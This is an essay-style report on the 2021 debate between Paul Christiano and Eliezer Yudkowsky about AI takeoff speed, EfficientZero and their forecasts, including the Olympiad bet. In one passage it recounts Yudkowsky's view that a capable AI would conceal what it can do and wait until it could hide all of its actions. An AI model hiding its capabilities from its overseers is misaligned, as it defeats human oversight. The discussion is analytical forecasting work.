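# Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and the evolution of human intelligence

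## The two views of takeoff and the earlier argument about chimpanzees

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who study the risks of AI have argued for years about how abrupt it will be, because that affects how people can prepare. If weaker systems upend the economy first, governments and researchers will see the danger coming and can test safety methods on AIs that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful. If the change comes all at once, researchers will have to develop those methods before AI has visibly changed the world, and the methods will have to work the first time.

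In the first famous round of this argument, in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual change like the industrial revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected the change to take between hours and a few years. By 2021 Paul Christiano had taken over the gradualist side, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano had worked at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback and then founded the Alignment Research Center.

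In the autumn of 2021 MIRI opened several Discord channels so that Yudkowsky could argue with people who disagreed with him. Ngo and Yudkowsky, who held the first conversation, describe the transcripts as a complete record with little editing beyond fixing typos. The conversation covered in this report ran, by MIRI's dating, from 19 October to 27 November 2021. It appeared on the forum LessWrong on 23 February 2022, and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) listed it among the last of the series. Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent much of September 2021 arguing about takeoff, and the later exchange is hard to follow without that earlier argument.

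### The doubling test

Older definitions classified takeoffs by how long they took. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that this leaves unclear what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred. Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" supplied a criterion by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In a fast takeoff, no such four-year doubling comes first.

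Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff involves growth almost seven times as fast as today's. Bostrom would probably have called this a moderate takeoff.

Christiano holds the slow view less firmly than his role in the debate suggests. In the comments under the published transcript, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff as the test defines it, and perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky expects. He first said that the threshold had no historical precedent. A reader objected that AI Impacts had found precedents between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, using estimates of ancient output scaled to the slower growth of the time. Christiano conceded the point and compared a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

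*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI can improve gradually and still fail the test, because a sector hardly affects total output while it is small. Suppose everything outside AI grows by 3% a year, and the AI sector starts tiny and triples every year. When the first one-year doubling of total output begins, output has grown about 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI sector quadruples every year instead, that four-year growth is only about 1.7-fold. The takeoff then counts as fast, even though nothing about the technology has jumped, because the test measures economic warning.

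Yudkowsky expects almost no such warning. On 14 September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and they published the commentary that November with the live debate that followed. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thinks AI could keep advancing until then, but that regulation and slow institutions will keep its abilities out of the economic statistics. He noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic. An AI that can drive a car still needs permission to use the road. He also expects a sufficiently capable AI to hide what it can do. If it could conceal only 95% of its actions, it would have good reason to wait until it could conceal all of them.

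This makes the two views hard to tell apart by observation. As Alexander remarks, steady growth followed by sudden death looks the same as steady growth until the deaths occur. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent months looking for a disagreement to bet on and made only one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Crowded fields and critical piles

Christiano argues that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of AGI would still have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He concludes that the worse version will come first and change the world before the better one exists. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

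In the November conversation, Christiano reduced his view to two rules of thumb. When many people work on a problem and have been making slow, steady progress, giant jumps are rare and most progress does not come from them. When a lot of money is at stake, many people will work on the problem. AI that could transform the world is worth an enormous amount of money, so many people should be working on it and progress should be gradual. Christiano offered these rules as claims about what typically happens, which is sensible, but it also means that any single jump is only weak evidence against his view.

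One reader of the transcript objected that the rule depends on how broadly one defines a field. Heavier-than-air flight was neglected when the Wright brothers took it up, but flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was less neglected. After any surprise, a defender of the rule can define the field narrowly enough that it was uncrowded. Christiano answered that new technologies usually start out worse than what they replace, and that in important areas they attract serious investment well before they catch up. An observer would then see the new technology's performance curve approaching the old one's. This answer helps because observers can check it before the curves cross.

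Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a core that starts to work once enough pieces come together. In his September commentary, he sketched the pieces for humans as perception with some control over imagination, a library of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills. Chimpanzees have all of these, he wrote, and adding some reflection gives a human. The owners of an AI at the same point could make its brain a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, which no primate could do.

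He uses the nuclear chain reaction to model how small changes in design could produce a huge change in output. Each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, so after *n* generations one neutron has become *k*ⁿ. After ten thousand generations, that is about 0.00005 neutrons if *k* is 0.999 and about 22,000 if *k* is 1.001. An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold, where each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement.

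Alexander could not make the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction fit, because improvements to a program mostly do not get lost the way neutrons do. Any AI that can reliably improve itself has therefore already passed the threshold, and the open question is how quickly the improvements come. In Christiano's picture, AI first doubles the speed of all AI research, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to a year. So the gradual view also ends in an intelligence explosion, after a period of visible acceleration.

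### The argument from chimpanzees

None of this shows that minds in particular behave like uranium. For that, Yudkowsky leaned on one historical case.

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, which is recent compared with the half a billion years in which animals had been evolving brains. Natural selection can't add many genes in so short a time, so the two species share most of their brain design (Yudkowsky put it at 95% or more), although the human brain is three to four times as large. Yet chimpanzees don't have even 10% of the human impact on the world. They can't drive cars, for example, even at ten times the human accident rate. So a mind with nearly all the parts of a human mind can have almost none of its impact until a modest addition supplies the rest. If AI goes the same way, the last system before AGI will be worth about as much to the economy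 as a chimpanzee, and there will be no four-year doubling of the economy before AGI.

Alexander calculated that if the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since the 1950s, seven million years correspond to about one year. He called the comparison forced, and it is, because nothing links the pace of evolution to the pace of AI research.

Christiano considered this the best argument for fast takeoff and answered it in "Takeoff speeds". Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up culture. Those skills had little to do with whether a chimpanzee survived and bred, so simple changes that would have greatly improved them could go unused for millions of years. Natural selection has no foresight, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that mostly benefits the group. When circumstances changed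 and such skills began to help individuals survive and breed, they could improve very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, revenue rises sharply that day, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything before.

Christiano also argued that the leap from ape to human can provide only limited evidence that intelligence is jumpy by nature. Even if intelligence is not jumpy, misdirected selection could have caused the leap. If that explanation has probability *s* and would make the leap nearly certain, then the leap had a probability of at least about *s* without jumpiness. The leap therefore cannot favour the "jumpy" hypothesis by a factor of more than about 1/*s*. Someone who gives the explanation an even chance can at most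 double their odds on jumpiness, which would raise a 20% belief to 33%.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that stories that explain away the few awkward data points often deserve a low prior, and a low *s* raises the ceiling. His main answer, though, was that chimpanzees are useless at building nuclear plants because they are not general. Evolution shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and those brains turned out to handle metallurgy and nuclear physics as well. A few added genes gave humans access to all those domains at once. Whatever evolution was or was not selecting for, he argued, there are parts of the space of possible minds where a slight change to the design yields "a lump of capability".

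That much seems right, and Christiano's reply does not answer it. But while it establishes that such a place exists, it provides little evidence about what AI developers will pass on the way there. Yudkowsky granted that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality on purpose, and that the training methods of the day gave systems like the language model GPT-3 a broad, shallow competence that no animal had. He objected that Christiano needed a very specific situation, in which an AI was general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to build its successor, and nobody found anything deeper in the meantime. This objection has force against the four-year test, but less against the milder claim that useful AI comes before overwhelming AI.

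A core of intelligence is also hard to judge if nobody describes it. In a later session with Yudkowsky, Ngo noted that Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to directly explain his model of the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

### Did evolution overlook something simple?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also commented on the November conversation, had tried to test Christiano's reply a year earlier, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He split the reply into two questions. Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture? And will humans continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs? He later explained that by a simple change he meant one that perhaps 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for early forms of culture could produce.

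Ngo put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second. Christiano's reply needs a yes to both, so if the two are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding. Ngo still moved only slightly towards very fast takeoff, because he doubted that these questions captured most of what matters. That was reasonable, because even if the reply fails and the argument from chimpanzees stands, that argument is still an analogy.

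Chimpanzees have decent memory and social skills but lack language, teaching and close imitation. Ngo put 40% on the explanation that these cultural skills are of little use until a species is nearly human in other ways. Work by Lewis and Laland suggests how this could be true. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of learners lasts on average 1/(1−*p*) steps, which is ten steps at 90%, twenty at 95% and a hundred at 99%. A small gain in accuracy therefore greatly increases what a culture can keep. A commenter replied that skills differ in difficulty, so even if each has its own threshold, the number of skills a group can keep may still rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that the argument was not conclusive.

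He gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that culture would have been useful but selection did not favour it directly. This is the only explanation that favours Christiano. Selection may not have favoured culture directly because a speaker needs a listener who has some reason to trust them. Ngo noted, however, that altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, probably by starting among kin. The last 15% went to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to acquire without advanced general abilities.

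On the question about AI developers, Ngo recalled that the field largely dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He added that developers choose a training target and leave the details of a modern network to an optimiser, which may miss what they wanted, much as evolution missed culture. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, thought this misread the argument, because evolution was selecting for something other than culture and so had not failed. He thought developers as clumsy as evolution would still make gradual progress, provided they kept judging their systems by usefulness. Shah reads Christiano more accurately, but a narrower form of Ngo's worry remains, since developers can want usefulness and still train for whatever is easiest to measure.

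### Culture as the missing difference

Another explanation for the gap is the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans outperform chimpanzees mainly because they can learn from other humans and so inherit what earlier generations worked out. Young children do far better than chimpanzees on tests of imitative learning, but not on tests of working memory or understanding simple physical systems. Children who grow up without human company do not become impressive thinkers. For most of the time that people with modern brains have existed, they had no farms, metals or science.

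If this is right, the human leap had a cause that need not apply to AI. Early hominids had little culture to learn from, so there was little pressure to become good at learning it, and without good learners the culture did not grow. Once the process started, better learning skills and growing knowledge reinforced each other. A language model, by contrast, has a vast written record available from the start of training. Quintin Pope's essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* similarly argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution.

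Yudkowsky's argument loses much of its force here, though not all. Something in the brain had to change before culture could build up, and the ability to use a written record might also appear abruptly. The reassurance also holds only while humans produce nearly all knowledge, so that the stock of it stays roughly fixed as the systems improve. Once AIs add substantially to that stock, they too will be learning from a body of knowledge that grows with their ability.

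## EfficientZero: whether an Atari result was a surprising jump

Machine learning produces new results every week, so it is easier to check how often progress jumps there than in human evolution, where the leap happened once and can't be rerun. On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky showed Christiano a possible example of a jump, a program called EfficientZero that had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of practice. He wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". Two days later he took this back, and by the end of the month he had conceded a point to Christiano.

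### What EfficientZero does

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from a reward, such as the score in a game, and usually needs an enormous amount of practice. DQN, an early Atari program from the laboratory DeepMind, played 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours. The Atari 100k test measures sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance. It allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. A step is one decision by the player, and the game repeats each chosen action for four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames per game, or a little under two hours of play. Yudkowsky took the 100,000 to be frames, so he underestimated the limit by a factor of four.

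Researchers rescale each Atari score so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester, who like EfficientZero had two hours to practise, counts as 100%. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) first reported a mean of 190.4% and a median of 116.0% for EfficientZero, later revised to 194.3% and 109.0%. No earlier program had beaten the human mean or median on so little data. A few games account for much of EfficientZero's mean. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the human 30.5 and EfficientZero 414.1, which gives EfficientZero a rescaled score of about 1,430%. Breakout and Demon Attack together contribute about 42% of the sum of the 26 rescaled scores, and EfficientZero scored below the human in 12 of the 26 games.

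EfficientZero builds on MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019. MuZero turns the screen into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and learns a model that predicts how each action will change that state. Before it moves, it uses the model to try out many sequences of actions. MuZero trains the model only to predict rewards, good moves and the value of a position. It doesn't directly train the predicted states to be accurate, and a reward is a single number that is often zero. This hardly matters with 20 billion frames of practice, but on the Atari 100k budget MuZero reached a mean of only 56%.

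The main change in EfficientZero is that the model is trained to predict its own next internal state. After each step, the program computes the state from the real next screen, and training moves the predicted state towards it. Since the state contains at least several hundred numbers, each step gives the model far more to learn from than a reward could. Ye and colleagues also made two smaller changes. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one, because it is easy to foresee that a player will miss the ball in Pong but hard to predict the exact frame in which they will lose the point. It also relies less on rewards from old games, which an earlier and worse version of the program played, and replaces the rewards it leaves out with an estimate from a fresh search. Ye and colleagues found that removing the self-prediction lowered the mean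 from 194% to 88%, while removing either of the other changes alone lowered it to roughly 147%.

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) had already described a program called SPR that learns to predict its own internal states up to five steps ahead. SPR picks the action with the highest predicted reward, without planning. Its median of 41.5% was 55% better than the previous record. EfficientZero combines SPR's richer predictions with MuZero's search. The AI researcher Beth Barnes, who was following the conversation, called the self-prediction "a super obvious thing to do" and wondered why DeepMind hadn't already tried it.

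### How large was the jump?

Ye and colleagues reported mean and median scores 170% and 180% better than the previous best. Shah at first read this as 1.7 and 1.8 times as good and didn't see a huge leap. He then corrected the figures to 2.7 and 2.8 times, which he thought was a bigger deal but still not crazy.

Yudkowsky considered such ratios almost meaningless and asked how much more data the previous best method would have needed to catch up. Christiano agreed that this was the natural unit, but nobody had measured it. Yudkowsky wrote to the first author, who replied that the runs would cost too much.

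In the forum post *EfficientZero* (2021), the pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed how much more data MuZero would need to match EfficientZero. On the same budget, a version of MuZero that relearns from its old games reached about 50% of the human score and EfficientZero about 190%. If scores rise in a straight line with data, MuZero would need 190/50 = 3.8 times as much. Gwern put the budget at 200,000 frames, which is half the true figure, but the error doesn't affect the ratio. The straight-line assumption is more doubtful because Atari learning curves often flatten, as Shah had pointed out. MuZero might therefore need much more than four times the data or might never catch up. Christiano suspected that the true figure was above four.

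Even so, he did not find a fourfold gain startling. He guessed that MuZero had needed half the data of the best method a year before, and that this method had improved fourfold on its predecessor. Yearly gains of 4, 2 and 4 times look like steady, rapid progress. He then noticed that SPR, not MuZero, had held the record in 2020. This helps his case, because a better record in 2020 leaves a smaller gain for 2021. Gwern's straight-line rule, applied to SPR's mean of 70%, gives a 2021 gain of only 2.7 times.

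EfficientZero can also be compared with a measured trend. Earlier in 2021, Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* used published training curves for 57 Atari games to estimate that sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, it would have improved by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 in the two years between MuZero and EfficientZero. The comparison is rough, since the Atari 100k games are fewer and easier. Dorner also found that progress was uneven, with hardly any in 2016, and thought that some of the gains of 2019 reflected renewed attention to small sample budgets more than new ideas. When work on small budgets is that new, a team that takes the trouble to combine two known methods can expect a large improvement.

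Yudkowsky replied that if Christiano could excuse a jump because few people had worked on the problem since MuZero, then the research that leads to AGI might be just as neglected. Christiano denied that he had to "defy or excuse" anything. He argued that a jump becomes less likely as more people work on a problem and as earlier progress gets slower, but its probability never reaches zero, and nobody can refute a forecaster by citing single events to which that forecaster gave 10%. He is right about how to judge forecasts, but the Atari result can't settle whether transformative AI will come from a crowded field.

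Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, could not see why the argument had continued after Gwern's estimate. The figures Yudkowsky first quoted, 200 million frames against 100,000, allowed for a gain of up to 2,000 times (500 times with the frames counted properly). Karnofsky had assumed that Yudkowsky meant at least a tenfold gain and would say "never mind" once the estimate fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky admitted that the confusion was probably his fault, because he had initially expected a factor of ten to a hundred. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years is the standard speed of software improvement, that it does not challenge Christiano's view, and that the conversation should have paused there.

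He also said that his forecast did not depend mainly on the size of an improvement. A tenfold gain could be enough, but he thought it much more likely that some innovation would make an impossible step possible but expensive. In the story he was drafting, Google Brain publishes something that looks like a 20% improvement, and it happens to let another project's AI keep learning as it runs. If the decisive innovation can look that modest in advance, benchmark records will be of little use in distinguishing his view from Christiano's until very late.

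### The Bayes point

On 26 November Christiano listed three facts in his favour. The gain had turned out much smaller than Yudkowsky first believed. DeepMind had published similar results, so outsiders had not pulled ahead of it. DeepMind also did not seem to have cared much about learning Atari from so little data. Christiano wrote that he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of the three had been true.

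The most interesting of these papers is DeepMind's *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), in which Anand, Walker and colleagues added several kinds of self-prediction to MuZero, including SPR's. They tested the result on Procgen, a set of Atari-like games with ever-changing levels, and on simulated tasks for a robot arm, so their scores don't show how it would have done on Atari 100k. Self-prediction helped on Procgen, and Gwern estimated by eye that it made MuZero about five times as sample-efficient early in training. Ankesh Anand was a joint first author of both this paper and the SPR paper, so someone who knew SPR well was already combining it with MuZero at DeepMind. Barnes heard from a friend there that the lab had tried the idea earlier, when it wasn't focused on data efficiency, but saw no benefit and ignored it for a while.

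Christiano's three facts are not three independent successes. If DeepMind didn't care about the metric, outsiders could make easy gains on it, which makes a jump more likely. That neglect would explain the jump, but it wouldn't show that progress is smooth. Two teams arriving at the same combination in the same month is better evidence of smooth progress, because it suggests that people in the field could see the next step.

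Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Christiano and granted him a Bayes point, which is credit for having given a higher probability than a rival did to something that then happened. He blamed part of his mistake on the "winner's curse of exciting news", meaning that the results that attract attention tend to look bigger than they are. But he added that even in a world of sharp jumps, progress has to look slow almost all the time, so Christiano would win small points in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

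Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano gives each new result a 10% chance of being a jump and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. Whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability gains credit, measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. One bit doubles the odds on that person's view. Christiano gains log₂(0.9/0.8) = 0.17 bits from each result that isn't a jump, and Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.2/0.1) = 1 bit from each jump. If a share *p* of results are jumps, they break even when *p* = 0.17 × (1 − *p*), which gives about 14.5%.

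By this reckoning Yudkowsky's remark is correct. If jumps make up 20% of results, Christiano wins four times out of five but still loses overall, gaining 13.6 bits per hundred results to Yudkowsky's 20. The same is true for rarer jumps. If Yudkowsky expects one a year, or a 1 in 52 chance in any given week, and Christiano thinks them half as likely, Christiano gains about 0.014 bits in each of the 51 weeks without a jump. That adds up to 0.72 bits, less than the one bit he loses in the remaining week.

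Such a contest takes a long time. In the weekly example, Yudkowsky gains 0.28 bits a year, so starting from even odds he would need about fifteen years to reach 20 to 1. With the 10% and 20% figures, reaching 20 to 1 takes around 70 results if Yudkowsky is right and around 80 if Christiano is. If EfficientZero counts as one dull result, it should move someone from 50% confidence in Christiano's view to 53%. The two would also have to choose the results before knowing how they came out. Yudkowsky picked EfficientZero because it looked like a jump, and a list compiled that way is weak evidence of how common jumps are.

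### Atari learning since 2021

Researchers still use Atari 100k in 2026, but the records have risen slowly since EfficientZero. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which keeps SPR's self-prediction, uses a much larger network and does no planning. BBF reached a mean of 225% but a median of only 92%, and it beat the human in 12 games, compared with 14 for EfficientZero. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean to 243% and the median to 129%, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still lists it as the best result.

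The 2026 papers mostly refine this work. In *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a single model plays all the games at 110% of the human score, whereas EfficientZero needed a separately trained network for each game. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) averages the estimates of five BBF networks. This raised the mean of the middle half of scores from 84% to 96%, using about eight times as much computation.

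In 2026, EfficientZero looks more like a jump than it did at the end of the argument. The best mean score rose from 44% to 243% between 2019 and 2024, and the step from SPR to EfficientZero accounts for about 60% of that rise. By this measure, most of the progress came in one jump, contrary to Christiano's rule of thumb that most progress does not come in giant jumps. But his rule was about fields where many people are working, and Yudkowsky himself had rejected scores as a measure. The later scores therefore weaken the case for the Bayes point, but not enough to withdraw it.

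Yudkowsky's view of the result's importance has held up less well. He brought it up because he thought programs of this kind were the central model for approaching AGI. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, and there is no clear public evidence that EfficientZero's methods were used to build them, although laboratories keep much of their training secret. Ye and colleagues had hoped that their work would help robots learn in the physical world. Christiano said in 2021 that he would be really surprised, not just "10% surprised", if the paper became a crucial ingredient in robotics. Three years later, Wang and colleagues still listed real-world robotic manipulation as something to test in future. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, ran BBF at a quarter of its best training intensity because they lacked the computing power for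 more.

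## Forecasts for the years to 2025 and how they turned out

Christiano kept asking for predictions in advance, because arguing about a result that is already public invites hindsight. On 4 November 2021 he told Yudkowsky that he expected to do better in "practically any category of predictions we can specify". Yudkowsky found it hard to name an event because he thought most of the future was unpredictable. Over the next forty minutes they still made rough forecasts about translation and self-driving cars. A related exchange that month led to their bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the only one of these forecasts for which both men gave a number.

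### Translation and driving

Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median answer was close to yes. He expected real-time translation about as good as that of a fairly skilled bilingual person who listens and types as fast as they can. Speech translation would probably work too, with more delay and at higher cost, but it wouldn't be built into ordinary video calls. His typical guess was that Google would be well ahead and give most translation away, at a cost of about $0.01 a word. That price was cautious, since GPT-3 already produced about 10,000 words per dollar, a hundredth of the cost, and Christiano was happy to use its price instead.

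Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation, and that most of them were applying existing techniques to new languages or making tiny improvements. He thought GPT-3 seemed to understand text well enough that it should make really good translation possible, if anyone worked out how to use it. But he thought people could go on failing to notice this "for arbitrarily long amounts of time". Christiano expected progress to look boring. Developers would train a big language model, train it further to read one language and write another, and finish with a smaller set of high-quality examples.

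In the 2024 evaluation by the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the leaders included Claude, a general language model from Anthropic, and Tower, a language model that Unbabel had specialised for translation. So Google did not have the large lead that Christiano had guessed. Google led a year later. Professional annotators judged translations of whole documents in that round (Kocmi 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*), and Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs, according to Lingohub, a company that sells translation software. Conventional commercial translation engines scored below the large language models.

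Dedicated translation systems still exist, but their builders now start from language models too. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a translation model from the company Cohere, describes an extended version of the 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the best systems, though the 2026 test is much harder. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe their entry for that harder test. They prompted language models to draft and refine several translations of each passage, then had language models compare the drafts in pairs and vote for the best.

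Yudkowsky correctly predicted that the knowledge inside a general language model would be enough for very good translation. His worry that the field might overlook this proved mistaken, and researchers got there by fairly unremarkable methods. Christiano also expected large language models to do the translating, so the result gives little reason to favor one man's view over the other's.

Christiano had pointed to a more useful test. He argued that if Yudkowsky thought a new idea from nowhere could destroy the leaders in AI, he should think the same could happen to Google in translation, and he asked why Yudkowsky gave the first a 50% chance and the second under 10%. Something similar did happen when companies that were mainly building general assistants overtook the conventional translation engines. But those companies were well known, and Christiano had counted people working on "adjacent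 stuff" as part of the competition.

Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. If it did, he thought Tesla would probably be worth more than $3 trillion, and he gave a two-thirds chance that its rival Waymo would also have reached many cities. If Tesla didn't have full self-driving, he gave Waymo a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big US cities. He said he didn't know whether the numbers made sense.

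At the end of 2024, Tesla's software still needed a human driver to supervise it. Waymo was carrying the general public without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, far short of half the big cities. Neither company had succeeded by Christiano's standard, an outcome to which he had given a probability of 2/3 × 9/10 = 60%. That is a respectable forecast, but it doesn't show that he predicted better than Yudkowsky, who asked the question and gave no probabilities.

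### Will transformative AI come from a crowded field?

Christiano was far more confident about where transformative AI would come from, meaning AI that changes the world at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. When Yudkowsky asked, he agreed that his view depended on AGI emerging from mainstream research and not from an odd corner like learning Atari quickly. He ranked five fields from least to most crowded: EfficientZero's field, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected the field behind anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than all of these. He said that a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view, and would falsify it if the application were close to transformative AI.

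Christiano also estimated that language modelling in 2021 was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. World chip sales that year were about $556 billion, so his estimate puts language modelling between $56 million and $556 million. In 2026 the largest American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mostly for AI, which is the same order of magnitude as world chip sales. The two totals overlap because much of the money buys chips, but AI has grown roughly a thousandfold on his measure in five years.

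The forecast has held up very well so far. It could have failed if a small group with a neglected method had overtaken the big laboratories, but Yudkowsky had not firmly predicted that. When Karnofsky asked in November 2021 about a team with a few million dollars a year overtaking laboratories with more than a billion, Yudkowsky replied that his view allowed it but that he no longer considered it the most likely outcome. He noted that recent results had come from people spending huge amounts on computing, which had been much less true when he argued with Hanson in 2008.

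The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and GPT-3 from 2020, when the field was still small by Christiano's own standard. Most of the money arrived after the method had begun to work. Christiano could reply, as he did about flight, that serious investment arrives while a new technology is still catching up. The years since 2021 fit that description, but they also show that a small field can produce an idea that others later pay to scale up.

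Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pressed this difficulty in the comments under the transcript. She had raised the example of the Wright brothers and applied it to AI. If a small group built transformative AI with some new Technology X, a defender of Christiano's rule could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. The rule gives little reason for confidence unless someone can say beforehand why "AI" is the right field to count.

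Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to solar panels, rockets or semiconductors. If obscure inventions regularly overtook the best existing technology, this would be visible in the history of those industries, and he thought such leaps made up a minority of progress. For algorithmic problems that people care about, he guessed that about 10% of progress, on a logarithmic scale, came in big jumps. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look quite different within twenty years, but unlikely within five.

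Kosoy distinguished a jump in performance from a change in the rate of progress. A new idea often begins as only a slight improvement, so performance doesn't jump, but the idea can make later progress faster than the old trend implied. Christiano said this was broadly compatible with his view. However, it limits how much warning smooth progress can give. If a new idea can change the rate of progress, observers get some warning once the idea is working, but little before that.

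Translation illustrates Kosoy's point about boundaries. Someone who followed only conventional translation engines would have seen outsiders overtake them, while someone who followed language models would have seen them steadily improve at a skill they already had. Christiano's answer works best when the observer watches the broader field, but it is easier to recommend that in hindsight.

### The Olympiad bet

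In November 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) from 2022 to 2025 could win gold on it under the human time limit. Christiano recorded both predictions in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. At the IMO, the world's best secondary-school students work on six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and about 8% of them win gold.

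Christiano thought gold was partly a matter of luck. In some years solving four problems is enough, some problems can be solved by mechanical methods that are easy for a computer but impractical for a human, and the AI had four chances at an easy set. He was more confident that the hardest problems were very hard for machines, so he gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He specified in advance that this would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. In those cases, problem 3 would count instead.

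Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) described the first serious attempt, in which two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. The result didn't meet the conditions of Christiano's 4% forecast, for two reasons. His rule selected problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the programs didn't solve problem 3. People had also translated the problems into a formal language beforehand, and the programs needed up to three days for some of them.

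Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's system had solved five problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. The system read the official problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within four and a half hours, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded them. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental language model, graded by three former medallists. Neither system solved problem 6. Because it was a combinatorics problem, Christiano's rule still counted it as the hardest problem this time, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen in 2025 either.

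Christiano confirmed that the forecast of an AI winning gold at the International Math Olympiad had come true. Manifold's prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, depended on Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledging success. It resolved to yes on 9 December 2025.

Both men thought an AI was unlikely to win gold, but Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so he gained one bit of credit by the scoring used for EfficientZero. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky could have gained more by committing to a higher probability, as Christiano had invited him to do. One commenter who said 30% would have gained 1.9 bits. Christiano had at first written that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but he withdrew this as a recommendation because neither of them had thought carefully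 about the question.

He made no such gain on the hardest problem. Christiano's 4% looks good in retrospect, but Yudkowsky never offered a competing figure.

### What the gold medal says about takeoff

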